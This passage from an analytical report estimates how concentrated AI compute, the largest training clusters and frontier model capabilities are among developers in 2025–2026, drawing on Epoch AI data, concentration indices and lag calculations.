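The order at the top is less clear, and either OpenAI or Google DeepMind could have been first. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that two companies' ranges can overlap even when one company almost certainly has more. If both estimates depend on the same uncertain total of Nvidia chips, for example, an error in that total moves them in the same direction. That offers little help here, because OpenAI's estimate comes mainly from electrical power and Google DeepMind's from guesses about how Google divides up its chips.

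Leaving out Chinese developers is a bigger gap. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American companies so far, which Epoch attributes to the progress of its research, not to a view that Chinese labs matter less. Chinese owners' 5% of the chips sold would be about 1 million H100-equivalents. If a single Chinese developer controlled all of them, it would have as much compute as Meta, and the effective number would rise from 4.5 to 5.4. If five Chinese developers shared them equally, the effective number would rise to 6.0, but each would have only about a ninth of OpenAI's compute and would be a much weaker rival than the single developer.

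### Most of the world's compute is elsewhere

The five developers' 6.13 million H100-equivalents made up about 38% of the world's running compute if chips enter use three months after sale, or 51% if they take six months. In May 2026, before the detailed estimates for each developer, Epoch AI concluded that the five probably used less than half. It put OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together at 20–30%, and the labs inside Google and Meta at about 15%. The rest goes to smaller AI developers, people running open-weight models, recommendation systems, and AI for images, biology and robotics, among other things.

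Nobody has a full breakdown of that remainder, so the HHI for the whole world is uncertain. If the remainder were spread over very many small users, the index would be 0.03 and the effective number about 31. That is much more reassuring than 4.5, but it is a bad measure of how many rivals a leading developer has, because most of the additional users don't build frontier models. A company that uses its chips to recommend videos, for example, could not quickly become a competitor.

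The world total, by contrast, shows how much compute the leader's rivals could still buy or rent, and whether everyone else together would have more than the leader. A developer with half of the five's compute but only a fifth of the world's would still face a large pool of chips outside its control. If it had half of the world's, its rivals would have much less to draw on.

In the same analysis, Epoch AI asks how long that pool might last. It supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's compute and that their compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

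Share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The two developers' combined share reaches about 41% after two and a half years and a little over 80% after five. If each held 40% and the remaining fifth were spread thinly among everyone else, the world HHI would be about 0.32 and the effective number about 3, down from 31 today.

The result depends heavily on the growth rates. According to more recent figures from Epoch AI, quarterly sales of new compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock grew at that rate and the two leaders still quadrupled theirs each year, they would reach 80% in about three years instead of five.

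This is an illustration, not a forecast, and the trend can't continue for long, since the share would pass 100% in the sixth year. Long-term contracts already cover much of the world's cloud compute, so the two companies might have to buy out other customers. Once they used most of the chips, they could quadruple their compute only if chip production grew as fast. Epoch AI calculates that spending on AI chips and data centres would then have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers that feasible only if AI sharply accelerates economic growth. It expects the leading developers' compute to grow more slowly, or those developers to come to dominate the industry, or both.

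### What has changed during 2026

Epoch AI has published no formal estimate for the end of 2026, but its documentation lists several signs of rapid growth. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute during the year, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend around $6 billion in the second quarter, nearly as much as in the whole of 2025. Some analysts expected each company to end 2026 with 5 or 6 gigawatts. If so, Anthropic would have caught up with OpenAI in power capacity, though not necessarily in H100-equivalents.

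Part of Anthropic's growth came from renting a competitor's compute. In May 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of the Colossus 1 data centre (about 280,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2. If Colossus 1 alone had moved from SpaceX to Anthropic in December 2025, with everything else the same, the effective number of developers would have fallen from 4.5 to 4.3. But SpaceX was also building quickly, and Epoch AI thinks that SpaceXAI still had around 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, almost twice what it had at the end of 2025. From October, SpaceX was due to rent about 280,000 more to Google.

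New supply is also arriving fast enough to change which developers control the most compute. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter and more than OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2025. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports a plan by Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to support more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The two developers had about 3.3 gigawatts combined in December 2025. Plans on this scale often slip, but if this one succeeds, other developers will need very large deals of their own to keep their shares of the world's compute.

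### What a share of compute shows about power

Compute limits how much a developer can do at once. Epoch AI estimates that 1 million H100-equivalents are enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would have to choose among experiments that the leader could run at once. If AI systems did most of its research, it would also be able to run far fewer of those systems. A large and growing lead in compute is therefore a reason to worry that rivals will fall behind.

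However, developers with equal shares of compute may not be equally capable. Meta's lab had more than four fifths as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, but in August 2026 its best model scored 7 points lower than Anthropic's on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google DeepMind had a third more compute than Anthropic and also scored lower. Moonshot narrowly outscored Google DeepMind but is not among the five developers that Epoch AI believes had the most compute. Better methods, data or staff can make up for a shortage of chips, at least for a while.

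The totals also don't show how much compute goes to building better models. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute, about 870,000 H100-equivalents, for research and training, and the rest to serve customers. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training. If 60% of its chips went to that work, it used about 710,000 H100-equivalents, or 82% of OpenAI's amount, although its total compute was only 68% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may therefore have been a closer rival than the table suggests.

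A developer could also move chips from serving customers to research if it thought a short burst of progress was worth the lost revenue. This would be harder with chips that a cloud company uses to run the developer's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI says that including or excluding such chips could change its estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10–25%.

Compute figures are also out of date by the time they are published. Epoch AI published its December 2025 estimates in September 2026, and a developer whose compute quadruples every year would have had nearly three times as much by then. Chip sales and construction plans are more current, but they are a less reliable guide to which developer will get the chips.

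The figures also don't show who could switch the machines off. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, almost all in other companies' data centres. One of Anthropic's main suppliers was Google, which builds competing models.

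## Who owns the largest AI training clusters?

A developer's total compute doesn't show how many of its chips can work together. During the main stage of training, chips exchange results constantly, so developers have tried to put as many as possible in one place. The company with the largest training cluster could attempt a training run that its rivals couldn't match. Outsiders can also check who has a cluster this large, because a site that uses as much electricity as a city is visible in satellite images.

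### A survey of 500 systems

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest historical survey, covering 501 systems from the start of 2019 to February 2025. It counts any group of AI chips on one continuous campus that began operating with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. The researchers found these systems through automated Google searches, existing lists and manual searches. They relied mainly on company announcements, Epoch AI's records of notable models and the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that owners enter voluntarily. They estimated each system's performance by adding up the maximum speeds that manufacturers advertise for its chips.

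The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each rose about 1.6-fold a year. In January 2019 the leading system was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 chips. In March 2025 it was SpaceXAI's Colossus, in Memphis, with 200,000 chips, about $7 billion of hardware and over 50 times Summit's performance.

Companies' share of total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The largest known public system in 2025, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance of Colossus. The United States had about 75% of total performance and China about 15%.

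The survey behind these shares covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues found about half of Meta's systems and none of Apple's, and they declined to calculate individual companies' shares because one extra system could change them substantially. The shift towards company ownership is the most reliable finding. Governments publish more about their systems, so most of the missing ones probably belong to companies, whose true combined share may be higher than 80%. The national shares are less certain. China's apparent share doubled to about 40% by early 2022 and then fell, and the researchers don't know whether the rise was real.

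### The ten largest operating sites

Epoch AI now tracks individual sites using satellite images, building permits and company statements. It ranks them by IT power, the electrical capacity available to computing hardware, excluding cooling. Where it knows how many chips a site has, it multiplies that number by the server power per chip. Otherwise it estimates the power from the cooling equipment visible from above, which is less reliable.

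The site with the highest estimated power capacity changed twice in the autumn of 2026. In September it was Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer Memphis site, with 946 MW. By 6 November it was New Carlisle, an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses, with 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, putting it back in first place. About 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so either site could be the larger.

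The top five in this table are from the ranking at the end of November. "Speculative" and "likely" are Epoch AI's own labels.

| Site | Chip owner | Main user | IT power (MW) | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, with others | 1,246 | Nov 2026 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | Nov 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | Nov 2026 |
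| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | Nov 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI (likely) | 636 | Nov 2026 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI (likely) | 369 | Jul 2026 |
| Google Pryor, Oklahoma | Google | Google DeepMind (speculative) | 368 | Aug 2026 |
| Google Columbus, Ohio | Google | Google DeepMind (speculative) | 303 | Aug 2026 |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | Anthropic | about 300 | Mar 2025 |
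| Amazon Madison, Mississippi | Amazon | Anthropic (speculative) | 284 | Jul 2026 |

The lower five rows are provisional. The figure for Colossus 1 is Pilz and colleagues' estimate, which includes cooling but predates an expansion. Other sites may belong in the list. Globaia (2026), which republished Epoch AI's site data in September, shows DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia at 240 MW, with a forecast of 473 MW from October. Another copy of Epoch AI's figures, *Map & projects*, ranked the QTS Richmond site second in June, at 658 MW. It was not in November's top five but may still be in the top ten. Neither copy lists an owner for these two sites.

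Ranked by compute instead of power, Abilene moves up to second with about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, and New Carlisle drops to third with 818,000 because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less computing per watt.

### The largest sites under construction

The next table shows the ten largest sites by the power they should have when finished. Some are already partly running. The first five come from Epoch AI's early November ranking. The other five come from the September data and are again provisional.

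| Site | Chip owner | Main user | Planned IT power (MW) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI (likely) | 2,263 | 2028 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,925 | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | 1,632 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, with others | 1,531 | 2027 |
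| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,400 | 2028 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 1,133 | 2027 |
| Goodnight, Texas | Google (speculative) | Google DeepMind (speculative) | 1,006 | 2027 |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 (likely) | OpenAI | 1,000 | 2028 |
| Stargate Michigan | Oracle | OpenAI | 988 | 2028 |

### Owners and users give different answers

The next table shows each holder's share of the ten sites' combined power, which is 6,043 MW for the operating sites and 14,628 MW for the planned ones. Each site counts wholly towards its main user, and Cedar Rapids counts as a separate holder.

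| Sites | Grouped by | CR1 | CR4 | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten operating | Chip owner | 0.26 (SpaceXAI) | 0.78 | 0.18 | 5.4 |
| Ten operating | Main user | 0.30 (OpenAI) | 0.89 | 0.23 | 4.3 |
| Ten planned | Chip owner | 0.28 (Oracle) | 0.68 | 0.16 | 6.2 |
| Ten planned | Main user | 0.51 (OpenAI) | 0.85 | 0.31 | 3.3 |

Among the operating sites, the effective number of owners is 5.4 and the effective number of users is 4.3. The number of users is lower mainly because OpenAI uses sites belonging to both Oracle and Microsoft, so two owners become one user. The gap doesn't depend on the provisional rows. For the top five sites alone, the figures are 4.7 and 3.7.

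If everything planned is built, ownership would become slightly less concentrated, but use would become much more concentrated. OpenAI would be the main user of half of the planned capacity, and the effective number of users would fall to 3.3. The combined share of the four largest users (CR4) does not reflect this change, because it would fall slightly.

The figures by user depend on guesses about who uses each site. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* (2026) describes the site as only "possibly used by Anthropic". Colossus 2 affects the figures much more because of its size. SpaceX rents part of it to Anthropic. If each company used half, Anthropic would have the largest share of capacity at operating sites, 37%, and the effective number of users would fall from 4.3 to 3.8. Microsoft probably also uses the Fairwater sites itself. If it were the main user of Fairwater Wisconsin, OpenAI's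 share of planned capacity would fall from 51% to 35%, and the effective number would rise from 3.3 to 5.0. The forecast that users will become more concentrated therefore depends largely on one site, which in July had only 369 MW of its planned 2,263 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026).

### Why the largest site may not be the largest cluster

**Planned capacity can arrive late or not at all.** Only about a fifth of the planned capacity in the table was operating in November 2026. Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a good chance of completion, which excludes many announced projects. Meta says Hyperion will reach 5 gigawatts, but Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence for more than about a third of that. Even short-term forecasts can be wrong. In September, Epoch AI expected Prometheus to have 785 MW by the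 end of October, but at the end of November it put the site's capacity at 676 MW.

**One campus may hold several clusters.** Epoch AI counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data centre if they share a chip owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. Its *Colossus 2* (2026) cites a SpaceX filing that describes a cluster of 110,000 chips, a second cluster of 110,000 and an expansion of at least 220,000. If those groups didn't work together, the largest cluster at Colossus 2 in June 2026 had about half of the site's compute. But Epoch AI lists a Microsoft project in Abilene separately from the Oracle site at the same address, because the chips have a different owner.

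**One training run may use several campuses.** Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin are roughly 700 miles apart, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), but are connected by a dedicated optical network. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* describes the design as a way to make separate sites work as one machine. Together the sites had about 1,005 MW, nearly as much as New Carlisle. Pilz and colleagues expect more companies to spread training across sites, because on current trends the leading system would need 9 GW by 2030, more than any existing industrial facility uses.

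**Much of the work doesn't need one large site.** In reinforcement learning, many copies of a model attempt tasks, and the developer adjusts the model to favour what worked. The copies can run in different places and send back only their results. Inference is even easier to divide because each request can go to a separate machine. As developers spend more of their compute on these two activities, the size of their largest site matters less. Large sites also do many jobs at once. For example, the coding company Cursor trained its Composer model with reinforcement learning on Colossus 2, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster* by measuredai.

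The leading clusters have been larger than even the main stage of training required. From 2019 to 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues, the largest company systems had ten times the performance needed for the largest training runs. A rival with a cluster a tenth the size of the leader's could, in principle, have carried out the same run in the same time, but it would have had much less capacity for the experiments that come before a final run.

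**Some clusters may be secret.** Epoch AI's dataset covered about 26% of the world's AI compute at the end of March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, a repost of an Epoch AI analysis. The remaining 15 million H100-equivalents could fill about ten sites the size of Colossus 2, but most of them are probably in ordinary cloud data centres. Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first, so it thinks it has missed few that are larger than those it knows. Large sites are also hard to hide from its method, because a gigawatt of computing needs a lot of visible cooling equipment.

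A smaller cluster would be easier to hide, as would the user of a visible one. Satellite images don't show who is using a building, and even a familiar site can be hard to assess. In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei, in China, had about 130,000 H100-equivalents. By September it had lowered the estimate to 32,000.

Governments may have unreported clusters. Pilz and colleagues think they found a larger share of public systems than of private ones, but that is unlikely to be true of classified systems. A government could also rent capacity from a company, or order the company to provide it, and the site would still be listed under the company's name.

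### Has the largest cluster gone with the best model?

Evidence since 2024 suggests that the owner of the largest AI training cluster does not usually have the highest-scoring model. Epoch AI's history of which site had the most compute at each date can be compared with who held the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

- **August 2024:** Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, was the largest, but Anthropic had the best model.
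- **September 2024 to June 2025:** the largest site was Colossus, now called Colossus 1, but SpaceXAI never held the record, even after its very large training run for Grok 3. In early March 2025 OpenAI had the best model.
- **June 2025 to May 2026:** New Carlisle was the largest site for most of this time, but its user, Anthropic, didn't have the best model at any point in it. Prometheus led briefly in the spring, and Meta has never held the record.

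From mid-October to late December 2025, Fairwater Atlanta was the largest site, and OpenAI was probably its main user. This was the only period before June 2026 when the largest site's main user could also have had the best model.

The comparison may be unfair, because a new cluster needs time to produce a model. Anthropic had the best model again in June 2026, a year after New Carlisle first became the largest site. SpaceXAI came within 0.6 points of the record in July 2025, about ten months after Colossus began operating. These cases suggest that a very large cluster can help after a delay, but two cases are weak evidence, and Anthropic had also improved its methods and rented other compute in the meantime. By August 2026, Anthropic had the best model and was one of several users of Colossus 2, the largest site. Anthropic rented its capacity there, so ownership alone would have pointed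 to SpaceXAI as the leader.

### What cluster ownership shows about unchecked power

To act unchecked, a company would need enough compute that nobody else could take away. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their clusters, so a supplier that objected to what they were doing might be able to cut them off. The more worrying figure is the share held by companies that own a large cluster and use it for their own models, which in the two tables are only SpaceXAI, Meta and Google. SpaceXAI has the largest such share of the operating sites. Its share is at most 21%, and the exact figure is uncertain because it shares Colossus 2. Meta has the largest such share of the planned sites, at 11%. By this measure, no company is close to controlling most of the largest clusters by itself.

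Cluster ownership gives earlier warning than most indicators. Sites in Epoch AI's data have typically taken 2 to 2.5 years to go from cleared land to a gigawatt of capacity, so observers can see a company's plans well before it can use the chips. If one company were set to own and use most of the large sites under construction, other companies and governments would have perhaps two years to respond.

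National governments may have more control over the clusters than any company does. All ten operating sites in the table are in the United States, so an HHI by country would be 1, the maximum. Of the planned capacity, 93% is in the United States and the rest is in Abu Dhabi. If the US government could direct the companies that own these clusters, it would control nearly all of the capacity in both tables, even though the effective number of owners is above five.

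## How many months behind the leader are the others?

Compute and clusters limit what a developer can do, but they don't show how good its models are. Analysts usually measure that by how many months the models lag behind the leader's. To calculate the lag, they have to place very different models on one scale and then convert distances on that scale into time. Their choices at each step can change the result by several months.

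### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark is a poor long-term scale because the best models tend to get nearly everything right within one to three years, as Epoch AI points out. The ECI avoids this problem because its older, easier tests distinguish among weaker models and its newer, harder tests distinguish among stronger ones.

For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives the result to expect from a model with a certain ECI score. Such a curve has the form

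expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ECI − d)))

where d is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the ECI score at which a model gets half marks, and a is how steeply results rise around that point. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2. A model with an ECI score of 150 would get 50%, one with 160 would get 88%, one with 170 would get 98%, and one with 180 would get 99.8%. The test clearly separates the first two models but hardly separates the last two, although the distance between them is the same.

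Epoch AI estimates all the curves and model scores together, so its estimate of each benchmark's difficulty depends on how well different models did on it. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. When the index launched, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR.

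A model's score can change after its release because scores are re-estimated with each new set of results. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in Epoch AI's analysis of January to May 2026, but 152.6 in the data Epoch AI used in September. That 2.5-point drop equals about two months of progress at the frontier, though the model itself had not changed.

### Two ways to turn points into months

One method uses dates. It takes the follower's score, finds the day on which the best score in the world first went above it, and counts the months since then. The other method, which gave the earlier counts of frontier developers, uses points:

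lag in months = 12 × (leader's score − follower's score) / frontier's yearly gain

In early September 2026, OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra had the best score, about 167, and its closest rival had about 165. At 14 points a year, the two-point gap equals about 1.7 months (12 × 2 / 14). An earlier trend estimate of 15 points a year gives 1.6 months. The date method gives only about three weeks, because a score of 165 would have beaten the mid-August record of 162.5.

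Neither figure means much, because the gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's 90% ranges for the top models of 2026 extend about three points either way, so the rival's model may have been better.

The next table applies both methods to Epoch AI's scores of 13 August 2026, when Anthropic led. The last column gives each developer's smallest and largest lag, measured by dates, since January 2025, or since July 2025 for Moonshot, which had no earlier score. Epoch AI published the scores but not the lags.

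| Developer | Best score | Lag by dates (months) | Lag by points (months) | Range of lag by dates (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 162.5 | 0 | 0 | 0–7 |
| OpenAI | 161.7 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0–2 |
| Moonshot | 157.3 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 4–11 |
| Google | 157.1 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 0–8 |
| Alibaba | 156.4 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 3–10 |
| SpaceXAI | 156.2 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 3–10 |
| DeepSeek | 155.2 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 1–12 |
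| Meta | 155.2 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 5–19 |
| Mistral | 142.5 | 19.8 | 17.1 | 8–20 |

Moonshot, Google and Alibaba have the same lag by dates because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro raised the record above all three of their scores on 5 March 2026. The choice of method also changes the number of frontier developers. With a six-month cut-off, there were six by points but only five by dates, because SpaceXAI's lag by dates was just over six months.

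Meta's range shows how suddenly a lag can change. On 7 April 2026 Meta's best model was a year old, and the company was almost 19 months behind. When it released Muse Spark the next day, its lag fell to under five months. A lag measured by dates grows by a month every month until the developer releases a better model, even if a much stronger one is nearly ready. A long lag is therefore weak evidence that a developer has dropped out for good.

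The date method is also sensitive to tiny differences in score. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025, and no other developer beat that until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within 0.2 points. The date method therefore puts OpenAI seven months ahead on the day before Google's release. The lead shrinks to 3.4 months if a follower within one point of the leader counts as level, and measuring by points gives 2.9 months.

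The date method does not measure how far a leader has just jumped. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, the record score rose from 158.6 to 161.7. Anthropic's lag by points rose from 2.2 to 5.0 months, but its lag by dates stayed at 2.5 months, and would have done so even if the new model had scored 180. The point method is therefore more useful to someone worried that one developer might suddenly pull away.

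### Open-weight models

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, with a 90% range of 7 to 11, according to Epoch AI. Epoch puts the lag at four months, but at a rate of 14 points a year, 8 points equals almost seven months.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI decides that an open-weight model has caught up with an earlier leader. It draws many random samples from its benchmark results, recalculates the index for each sample, and checks which model scores higher. The open-weight model counts as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI required it to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

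The rest of the difference probably comes from the yearly gain. The record rose faster than usual between August 2025 and April 2026, at about 16.5 points a year, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes 5.8 months.

The six-month figure is safer for judging whether others could still resist a leader, because under the 5% test uncertain cases count in the follower's favor. The gap has also widened slightly from the three-month average that Epoch AI found with the 5% test for January 2023 to October 2025.

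The open-weight lag also shows roughly how long only the companies selling access to closed models have a capability. After that, anyone with enough chips can run a model of similar ability, and the leader cannot withdraw it.

### Chinese models

From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after GPT-4's release.

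Chinese models were seven months behind on average, while open-weight models were only three months behind over almost the same period, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models had open weights. The two studies used different tests. For the Chinese comparison, Epoch AI treated models as level if their scores were within one point, which is usually stricter than the 5% test. American open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama series, may also have shortened the open-weight lag in 2023 and 2024. The two averages therefore can't show whether Chinese developers are slower than other developers of open-weight models.

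Chinese developers have narrowed the gap somewhat since then. None had passed o3 by the end of 2025, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it on 27 January 2026, a little over nine months after o3's release. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached 157.3 in July, a score the frontier had passed 4.4 months earlier. Measured by dates, the Chinese lag ranged from about four to nine months between January and August 2026. It peaked at about nine months just before Kimi K2.5 and at seven just before Kimi K3.

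### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The second-longest lead as of July 2026, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The sixteen models that took the record after GPT-4 and had lost it by June 2026 led for a median of 48 days. Gemini 2.5 Pro led for only 16 days.

The model that took the record often came from the same company as the one it replaced, so developers stayed in front for longer than these short leads suggest. OpenAI held the record for about six and a half months from September 2024, seven months from April 2025, and six months from December 2025. Google led for 39 of the 635 days between the release of o1-mini in September 2024 and Anthropic's return to first place in June 2026, and OpenAI led for the rest.

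OpenAI's advantage was usually small, however. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the gap between the leading developer and the next one peaked at 5.8 points, in late April and May 2026. If five points still correspond to a doubling, OpenAI's best model could then complete tasks a little more than twice as long as its nearest rival's best public model could. An advantage of that size could win customers, but it seems far too small to let one company dominate the others.

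The lead changed again in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra overtook Anthropic's best model. Both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Exame, 2026, *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*), and by late November Anthropic's most expensive public model was Fable 5.2 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

These models have probably raised the record. If Epoch AI's trend through June 2026 continued, the best score would have been about 168 in mid-November and would reach about 170 at the end of December, with a 90% range of 166 to 176. A developer whose best score was 157 in August and who released nothing better would go from about four and a half months behind to about eleven by the end of the year.

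### What a general score leaves out

The lead can differ from one index to another, as it did with the Arena ratings. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the ECI by about two points, but Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, put it level with Claude Fable 5.1 on its own index.

The index is least precise at the top when few benchmarks are still hard for the best models. Two leading models could then get similar scores even if one were much stronger, so a real lead can look smaller than it is. Epoch AI keeps adding harder tests to prevent this, and it says seven of the benchmarks it added around the start of July 2026 became part of the index.

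Developers can train a model to do well on well-known benchmarks without improving it as much for other work, and they can publish only their best results. Epoch AI limits the effect of selective publishing by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. Training for benchmarks is harder to correct for, and it probably affects some developers more than others. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and Epoch AI considers it plausible that their developers optimise harder for the public ones. If so, the true lag of open-weight models is longer than either the four-month or the six-month estimate.

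Epoch AI warns that a specialised model can get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field. The most important such field is cyber attack. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a model with the skills of an advanced security researcher, and refused to release it to the public until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities. That June, 21 major organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos, according to Epoch AI. Mythos probably contributed to the rise, since Anthropic's partners had used it to look for such flaws. Epoch AI now publishes a separate cyber index, with tests that its general index leaves out.

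### Unreleased models

The index covers only models with enough public test results, and each company decides when to release its models. If the leader and the follower each keep their best model private for some time, the true lag is

true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

If the public lag is two months, but the leader had its model for six months before releasing it and the follower had its own for one month, the true lag is seven months. If the delays were swapped, the apparent follower would be three months ahead.

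Something like the second case may have happened in August 2026. On August 13, OpenAI's best public model was 0.8 points behind Anthropic's. But OpenAI was already slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Astra came out three weeks later and scored about 4.5 points above Anthropic's best public model in August.

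Anthropic also had a stronger, unreleased model, which it called "Model 2" in a report that August. It said staff used the model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. According to Axios, the company saw a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, but a smaller one than between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos. Outsiders therefore can't tell which company had the strongest model that month.

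In April, Anthropic was three to four months behind OpenAI on the public index when it announced it was holding back Mythos Preview. Axios reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small group of companies. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), days after OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, it disclosed that a still more powerful unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics.

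The gap between public and private models may have grown since then. Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than their public ones, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies think these models are too powerful to release safely. People inside the companies are debating, among other things, whether to keep future frontier models internal and whether to go on training new ones, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*.

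This evidence comes mainly from anonymous employees, and no outsider has published test scores for the models. The strongest public support comes from mathematics. Exame reported that a research version of Claude helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another famous open problem. It also reported that the communities behind the proof-checking software Lean and its library Mathlib said they had formally verified the proof. But a model that is far ahead in mathematics may not be as far ahead at other work.

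Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a general halt to releases. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may hold models back even at a commercial cost.

If the leading companies kept their best models private, public comparisons would become dangerously misleading. The highest public score would stop rising while followers continued to improve. A follower five points behind and gaining 14 points a year would draw level in a little over four months. More developers would then appear to be at the frontier, even though the companies with private models could be pulling further ahead.

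### How much warning a lag gives

A lag is a rough estimate of how long a leader would have a new capability to itself. If the runner-up is three months behind and keeps improving at the same pace, it will have a model comparable to the leader's current one in about three months. But if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, a three-month lead could matter much more than it does today.

Public scores offer some reassurance about the recent past, because they show no developer so far ahead that the others would have needed years to catch up. Since early 2025, the runner-up has never been more than about seven months behind the leader by dates, or five months by points. From May 2025 to August 2026, at least three developers were always within about eight months of the leader by dates.

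A growing lag is a stronger warning sign than a long one. Individual releases move the figures by months, so one jump is weak evidence that a developer is pulling away. It would be much stronger evidence if the gap in points between the leader and the runner-up grew over several releases in a row. This would be visible in public data only if the leader kept releasing its best models.

Even if the leader held back its strongest models, outsiders could measure its lead if developers had to give independent testers access to their strongest internal models and publish the scores with the date each model was ready. Anthropic's account of Model 2 revealed that a stronger model existed, but without scores nobody outside the company can tell how many points or months a "noticeable improvement" represents.

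## Which frontier developers are independent of one another?

Lists of frontier developers usually count each company once. But Google owns part of Anthropic and rents computing capacity to it, SpaceX rents data centres to both companies, and Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI and one of its main suppliers. If one company on a list could stop another from working, the list overstates the number of independent developers.

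Two developers are independent if each could keep building and using frontier models even if the other, or the other's owner or supplier, objected. Applying this test requires knowing what the objector could withdraw or forbid, how much of the developer's work would stop, and how long the developer would take to find a replacement. A developer that rents a tenth of its compute from a rival could lose that compute and barely slow down, but one that rents nine tenths would probably fall behind the frontier before it found enough new capacity.

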